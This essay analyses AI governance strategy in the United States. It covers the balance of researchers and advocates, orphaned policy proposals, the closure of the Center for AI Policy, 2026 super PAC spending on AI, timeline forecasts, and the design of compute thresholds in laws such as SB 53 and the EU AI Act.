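Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He searched the websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, and classified people mainly by job title. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, and government relations and communications staff counted as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did.

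He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical AI safety researchers, groups that recruit or train people, and British groups such as GovAI. He also left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, because they mostly study AI's progress rather than how to govern it, and the ten people at his own organisation, because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates would have made the ratio 3.1, and also counting Epoch's staff as researchers would have brought it back up to 3.4.

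Outsiders can't easily check the count, because Green-Lowe didn't publish his list. Some organisations avoid public association with AI safety, and he feared that naming them would distract from his argument. He offered to show the list privately to people with a good reason to see it. He had an interest in the result, since he was running an advocacy group that most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund.

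The ratio counts both a policy analyst who drafts an incident-reporting bill and a fellow who writes about government after superintelligence as researchers, so it doesn't measure how much of the research is long-horizon. Someone could accept Green-Lowe's figures and still think, as Forethought does, that too few of those researchers study the long term.

Some researchers also brief politicians. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that each of them spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. That adds the equivalent of 10 advocates and removes 20 researchers, which still leaves almost three researchers for each advocate.

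### The staffing argument

Green-Lowe mainly argues that the value of a researcher depends on how many people the researcher helps. He compared the field to a crew building houses on a 300-acre site. In a crew of 1,000, it makes sense for one worker to survey full-time, because good plans help all the others. But two friends working alone will be lucky to finish a couple of houses in a year, however neatly they lay out the plots, so neither should survey full-time.

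Green-Lowe thought the central work in AI governance was done by governments, which can change AI companies' incentives. He placed advocates one step away from that work, people drafting bills two steps away, commentary on other people's proposals three, and general theories and forecasts at least four. On this view, a forecast helps only if a commentator uses it, a drafter uses the commentary, an advocate promotes the draft and a legislator votes for it. He would have put perhaps 10% or 20% of the field on drafting and related work, and most of the rest on advocacy.

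Green-Lowe gave no formula, but a simple one can test his argument. It is an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose the field has *A* advocates and *R* researchers, who all cost the same, and that

results = *A* × *R*^*a*.

The exponent *a* measures how much research helps, because 1% more research makes each advocate about *a*% more effective. Moving one person from research to advocacy raises results by about 1/*A* of their current level and lowers them by about *a*/*R*. The best division of a fixed number of staff makes the gain and the loss equal:

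1/*A* = *a*/*R*, so *R*/*A* = *a*.

A ratio of 3.6 is therefore best only if 1% more research makes each advocate about 3.6% more effective. Doubling the research would then make each advocate about 12 times as effective (2^3.6 ≈ 12), which is hard to believe. If each additional researcher adds less than the one before, *a* is below 1 and the field should have more advocates than researchers. For the 258 people in Green-Lowe's count, the formula gives these results:

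| Value of *a* | Best number of advocates | Best number of researchers | Results compared with the division he found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 207 | 52 | 2.6 times as good |
| 0.5 | 172 | 86 | 2.0 times as good |
| 1 | 129 | 129 | 1.5 times as good |
| 2 | 86 | 172 | 1.1 times as good |
| 3.6 | 56 | 202 | About the same |

The formula supports Green-Lowe, but it leaves out several things, including that advocacy probably has diminishing returns too. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If results rose only with the square root of the number of advocates, the best ratio would be 2*a*, and *a* would still have to be as high as 1.8 to justify the ratio he found.

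Advocates can also use a paper written five years ago or in another country, so they may need fewer new ones than the formula implies, at least until AI changes enough to make the old papers useless. On the other hand, AI companies, standards committees, officials and funders use research directly, and the formula leaves out that use.

The formula's most serious omission is the possibility that more advocacy makes results worse. A study that finds a policy harmful gives its advocates a reason to stop, though it doesn't make them more effective, and even a very small group would benefit from knowing this.

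### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe listed 11 "orphaned" policies to show that ideas were accumulating faster than anyone could use them. Researchers had proposed these policies, sometimes years earlier, but as far as he knew nobody had worked them out in adequate detail, let alone promoted them to the people who could adopt them.

In 2020, for example, GovAI proposed that AI companies promise to share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. The proposal included brackets like those of an income tax, but nobody had written the clause that a company would add to its charter. A 2021 proposal, also one of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, would have let AI companies discuss minimum safety standards without fear of prosecution under antitrust law, but nobody had drafted the letter for the responsible official to sign. Muehlhauser's list also included compulsory insurance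 for AI developers, a crisis hotline between governments and a treaty against autonomous weapons.

Green-Lowe acknowledged that some of these ideas had reached Congress, where Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill that would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. But he thought it was unclear how the verification would work, and a good deal of research on monitoring chips had not produced firm estimates of cost or time.

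Writing a bill can raise questions that researchers never have to answer in a paper. When the Center for AI Policy promoted its model bill, congressional offices often asked which department would run the proposed regulator. The Center's staff had considered NIST, the federal standards agency, but learned from people there that it did not want to enforce AI safety rules. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

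One reader replied that the field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because a few policies probably do most of the good, while others look promising at first but prove impractical or harmful. People should therefore discard some at every stage. The reader quickly rated ten of the 11 ideas and called only four "robustly good", one of which was not urgent. The reader found it hard to say whether three others would have a good or bad effect: easier visas for AI researchers, compulsory insurance, and action against autonomous weapons.

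Green-Lowe agreed that the field could reasonably have five to ten times as many ideas as drafts, but he objected to spending five to ten times as much time on ideas. If an idea takes a week and a draft takes ten weeks, a field that produces ten ideas for every draft should divide its time equally between the two. The reader's argument therefore justifies a long list of unused ideas, but not necessarily a large majority of researchers. It would justify more researchers if checking ideas for hidden harms takes much longer than thinking of them, which seems likely for the most ambitious proposals.

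### Whether failed advocacy does more harm

A bad research paper usually wastes some money and its author's time, but a bad advocacy campaign can leave behind a harmful law or convince one political party that AI safety is the other party's cause. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, who wanted more advocacy, accepted that such harm can last, since Congress has historically repealed fewer than one law in full per two-year term. Funders therefore have good reason to demand more of the people who lead advocacy groups than of those who lead research groups.

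Green-Lowe thought this caution was misplaced, because he expected companies to keep building more powerful systems until one caused a catastrophe. He thought almost any AI governance policy would be a major improvement on that. He also thought that whether a bill passes depends more on the news and the strength of its supporters than on its quality, and he preferred many reasonable attempts to one perfect bill.

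Green-Lowe disagrees with Muehlhauser mainly on this point. Muehlhauser believed that any of his own twelve ideas might do more harm than good. If that risk is as small as Green-Lowe thinks, the field should hire advocates as fast as it can, but if Muehlhauser is right, a larger team of advocates could do more damage. A funder can't determine from the staffing ratio which of them is right.

The former employee made the more modest case that politicians will argue about AI whatever safety groups do, so careful advocates who work with both parties may reduce the risk of polarisation. The employee added that people who worry about permanent mistakes can write an expiry date into a bill. In response to the fear that one group uses up the attention another needs, the employee cited Representative Bill Foster, who attended the Center's demonstration of AI risks and later went to other AI safety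 events.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years, its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and organised eight briefings. According to the former employee, three offices accepted the Center's changes to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers. The employee did not claim to know how much difference the Center had made overall.

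Some of the Center's problems were internal. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team left early. The employee had at first blamed funders' opposition to advocacy, but gave more weight to the Center's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. The employee still thought most funders set too high a standard for advocacy groups. The employee saw the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the Center, as the main exception.

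Green-Lowe put more of the blame on grantmakers' backgrounds. He studied the public profiles of staff at five AI safety funders and, counting partial experience as a fraction of a person, found the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 experts in political advocacy. He suspected that people from research backgrounds found research proposals easier to appreciate.

That may be true, but tax rules and fear of backlash would also lead funders to prefer research. Green-Lowe was also judging the qualifications of people who had turned him down. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025 and that Longview Philanthropy was looking for one that June, though he thought both had acted too late.

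A shortage of suitable people could be another obstacle. The former employee counted more than ten programmes that train AI safety researchers but none that trains advocates, and most advocates in the field had at least ten years' experience. Yet one British reader with five or six years of lobbying experience had found only one or two suitable jobs in AI safety after months of searching. Both accounts make sense if groups want very senior people and can't afford to train anyone else.

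### Money for lobbying and elections

In 2025 the former employee guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or $20 million of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy. The true share could have been anywhere from 1% to 15%, because funders don't publish every grant.

Anthropic alone has since given more than that sum. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, which lobbies for AI regulation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI regulation*. At $200,000 a person, $40 million would employ 200 people for a year, more than three times as many advocates as Green-Lowe counted. Much of the money may pay for advertising instead. According to Anthropic's statement in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), the money is for public education and policy work,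 and Public First Action can't use it to influence the election of any candidate.

Election money comes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded the rival Public First network to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, CNN).

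Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the Leading the Future network raised more than $125 million in 2025, by the network's own count. Its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The network's two other committees and a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors may explain some of the difference. On the other side, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

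NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives figures for the November 2026 elections, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
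| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

By these figures, the networks together spent at least $117 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker's lower total of $79 million, which covers only House and Senate seats. That total excludes, for example, the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. Public First's figure is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's conditions, under which $40 million of the $80 million could not support candidates. The group may have raised more money later or through its super PACs, or it may have counted advertisements about AI policy that didn't ask for votes.

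The networks' biggest fight was over the primary of Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's. Public First spent almost twice as much as its opponent and still lost, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

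After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so its high success rate is weak evidence of its influence. The most it spent on a competitive race was more than $4 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

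Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, to the House of Representatives. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' opposition to data centres with shaping important races, so candidates who favoured regulation might have done well without the group's money. Even after winning seats, supporters of a new federal law have to get a bill through both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, whereas opponents can block it at any of these stages. Supporters of regulation may therefore need many more advocates than the industry does to have the same effect.

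This money only partly addresses Green-Lowe's complaint. He wanted philanthropic funders to pay for people who meet legislators, but much of the new money comes from an AI company and goes to elections or public campaigns. PYMNTS reports that critics say Anthropic wants regulation that would hinder its competitors, although the company says its concern about safety is genuine. A group that gets half its money from Anthropic might also struggle to campaign for rules Anthropic opposes.

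Philanthropic funding for persuasion still seems modest. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants totalling about $1.16 million. Almost two-thirds of the money went to testing AI models and making the results comparable, and $301,600 went to a nonprofit that coordinates about 130 AI policy and biosecurity organisations. The grant closest to advocacy gave a British think tank $100,000 to conduct polls and work with the press to defend the country's AI safety institutions.

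## How AI timelines and the lifespan of laws change the balance

Green-Lowe wanted funders to pay for advocates immediately, partly because he thought little time was left. If people make the decisive choices about transformative AI within a few years, research that matures later can't influence those choices, and even a mediocre law may be worth having. If the choices come in the 2040s, rules written for today's models may be useless by then, and the questions that strategy researchers have left open will matter more. Two funders with different timelines could therefore disagree about whether to support a paper or a bill, even if they agree on the quality of both.

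Timing explains only part of the dispute. Forethought expects rapid change and still wants more research, because it thinks governments will have to settle some questions before AI can help answer them. Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm also remains on any timeline, since a short deadline doesn't make a harmful law good.

### When research arrives too late

Suppose a funder must choose between a policy project that pays off after one year and a research project that pays off after four. There is a probability *p* that the decisive choices come within three years, though not in the first year. Otherwise they come more than four years from now. The policy project is worth 10 units of benefit if the choices come early and 4 if they come late, because the rules will have partly gone out of date. The research is worth nothing if the choices come early and 12 units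 if they come late. The expected values are

policy: 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*

research: 12(1 − *p*).

| Chance of decisive choices within three years | Policy project | Research project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 2.4 |

The two are equal when 4 + 6*p* = 12 − 12*p*, which gives *p* = 8/18, or about 44%. Above that, the funder should choose the policy project. All the values are invented, and changing them shifts the break-even point a lot.

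| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| The law keeps its full value if the choices come late | 17% |
| The law is worthless if the choices come late | 55% |
| Half of the early choices come before the law takes effect | 62% |
| The research is worth 3 units even if the choices come early | 53% |

How long laws last makes the largest difference. A funder that expects them to last should prefer policy work even if it thinks an early decision is fairly unlikely. The last change reflects Dafoe's view that most of the value of research lies in the people it trains, who can give advice before they finish their papers.

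One year is optimistic for a federal law. In May 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that a bill introduced that month with massive support might produce effective regulation by October 2027, after Congress passed it and an agency hired staff and wrote the rules. Advocates would first have to build that support, which he thought would push the date to 2030. California was faster, taking about a year and a half from the early text of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53.

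Green-Lowe also thought the deadline for regulation might fall well before superintelligence arrives, because a government may find it hard to threaten a company whose software its armed forces depend on. If he is right, there is less time to legislate than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project published three sets of forecasts in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast arrival of an "automated coder" earlier, mainly because AI systems had improved at programming faster than the forecasters expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also admitted that their earlier method, which extrapolated the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, had a large weakness because nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated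 coder.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development much. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

In an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord said transformative AI was likely a decade away. He argued for "broad timelines", which allow a wide range of possible dates, and said AI self-improvement might not work at all.

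| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
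| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Toby Ord, July | Transformative AI | Likely a decade away |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. AI could take over AI research while remaining worse than a good lawyer or manager, and might then take years to transform the economy. But AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would probably transform it fairly soon, so Ord and the AI Futures Project also seem to disagree about the speed of progress. Ord gave his view four months before the November forecast, so he could not have known the evidence behind it.

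None of these milestones is the same as a decisive choice about AI. If such choices come around the time AI can do AI research, *p* is well above the example's 44% under the November forecast. Ord's estimate suggests a lower *p*, though a wide range of possible dates would keep it well above zero. A law that slowed development would change the forecast and could give a four-year research project time to finish.

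The new evidence in November came mainly from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers were still in control. An acceleration of that size had less than a 4% chance in the model behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

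One company supplied this evidence, and outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that real work was messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could reliably complete grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they examined.

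The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than that or if it depended on the crucial events happening in 2027. A large funder can sensibly apply this standard because it doesn't have to make the single choice in the example. The first few policy projects and the first few research projects probably do more good than later ones of the same kind, so funding a mixture can be better than funding either alone.

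### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

People who want to concentrate on short timelines often say that an AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives soon, and that fewer people are preparing for that. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor thought this left out several considerations. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note they called "rough", they compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They defined leverage as the expected impact of work if a given scenario occurs, however likely that scenario is.

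Longer timelines give the field time to grow and learn. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If its resources kept growing at that rate, they would be about 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027 (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 and 1.25⁸ ≈ 6.0). But governments and other donors would also have had time to act, so the best opportunities might be gone by then.

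The main new step in their argument concerns what happens after people avoid a takeover. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth more if the future it protects is likely to go well. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the probability that a world without an AI takeover would

- avoid a small group seizing nearly all power,
- avoid other catastrophes,
- give power to enough people with good values,
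- avoid later failures of moral reflection or bargaining.

They multiplied the four probabilities to get a rough value for the future in each scenario.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The same reduction in takeover risk is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. The 2027 scenario does worse mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 scenario does worse because Taylor and MacAskill thought that China was more likely to lead by then, and that a Chinese lead was more likely to end in extreme concentration of power.

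The numbers are weak. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, though this doesn't change the order of the scenarios. MacAskill and Taylor wrote that estimates made on a different day could have put 2027 first, and they considered the general method more important than the results.

Their advice depends on the type of work and who does it. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if timelines are short. Funders have more leverage if timelines run closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Work to improve a future in which AI does not take over, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, probably has the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years. This last conclusion favours Forethought's own research, much of which is of that kind.

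This is an argument for continuing to fund long-horizon research even if a short timeline is quite likely, but a funder still has to multiply leverage by probability. If the funder thought the 2027 scenario was three times as likely as the 2035 one, and could reduce takeover risk equally in both, MacAskill's 54% advantage for 2035 would not make it the better focus. The note appeared in January, and the November forecasts would shift many readers' probabilities toward the earlier scenario.

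### How long a compute threshold stays useful

Some offices told the Center for AI Policy that its model bill was not future-proof. The bill relied partly on training compute, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then in three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold in SB 53. If it halves every six months, the developer would need only a sixty-fourth of the threshold.

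A fixed threshold would still cover the newest and largest models, as long as developers kept using at least as much compute to train them. It would miss newer models that match the abilities of older ones with less compute. Those models matter more if the danger is a terrorist with a moderately capable model than if it is a company losing control of its best one. Compute may also be becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

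Green-Lowe replied that the new regulator could revise the thresholds, and that other sections of the bill dealt with dangerous models below them and harmless ones above them. He also thought temporary protection was worth having, since a law might prevent an AI-assisted pandemic in 2028 even if it was obsolete by 2032. Waiting would make sense only if a law would be easier to draft later, or if an outdated law would do more harm than good. He expected neither, because technology would change even faster in future and the bill's burdens were small compared with the harm of a catastrophe.

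His argument about temporary protection is strongest on short timelines. In the example, if the law later became worthless, the policy project's value would fall from 8.8 units to 8.0 with an 80% chance of early choices, and from 5.2 to 2.0 with a 20% chance. So people who expect transformative AI soon have little reason to worry that a law will become obsolete, while those who expect it in 2050 have strong reason to care about how easily the law can be changed.

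His claim that later drafters would find the task no easier is less convincing. Newsom's working group recommended using several kinds of measures, and research on testing models might produce better measures than compute. An outdated law can also do harm without imposing large costs if legislators believe it still works and turn to other subjects.

### Update clauses in enacted laws

The EU AI Act is more flexible. The European Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that its model poses no such risk despite being above the threshold.

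Only California's Legislature can change SB 53's definitions. SB 1047 would have given that power to a state board, and a draft of SB 53 would have given it to the attorney general, but the law Newsom signed includes neither provision. Green-Lowe's answer to obsolescence therefore depends on a part of the bill that may be removed in negotiation.

As AI companies grow, more of them will pass SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year and take on the law's main duties without any amendment. But the law may also miss more of the models that can do what today's largest models do.

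If an agency has the power to update a law, officials who dislike the law could raise the thresholds until hardly anyone has to comply. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the whole law, but opponents of the law would then only need to prevent a new vote for it to lapse. Both approaches still need people who will be following the subject in five years.

### First laws and later ones

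A first law may make the next one easier to pass by giving officials experience and showing legislators that companies can comply. But a failed attempt may discourage others. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, warned that if even California couldn't enact a fairly modest safety bill, policymakers elsewhere might conclude that the case for such a bill was weak.

Events after the veto of SB 1047 mostly count against that fear. California passed SB 53 a year later, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. But both governors insisted on weaker terms, and nobody knows whether a more modest first bill would have led to a stronger law by now.

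Green-Lowe didn't think waiting would have reduced the opposition. He counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI in 2024. Most of them would have had those jobs even without an AI safety bill, but he thought they were bound to notice one during the months it takes to pass. The companies would also have had more money and time to prepare if the bill had come later.

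The evidence that early choices become fixed is just as good. The compute threshold in Biden's executive order reappeared in both California bills and outlasted the order, and New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53. Companies benefit when states have similar rules, and once they have built their procedures around one set of definitions, they have a reason to oppose a different one.

A federal law that overrode state laws would make a poor design harder to correct, because Congress rarely repeals laws in full and states could no longer try alternatives. If such a law required only published safety frameworks, supporters of audits or licensing would have to persuade legislators to reopen a problem that many of them thought they had solved, probably after the policy window had closed. Which measures to require and who may revise them are therefore questions that deserve more research before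 a national law than before a state one, even for people who expect very short AI timelines.
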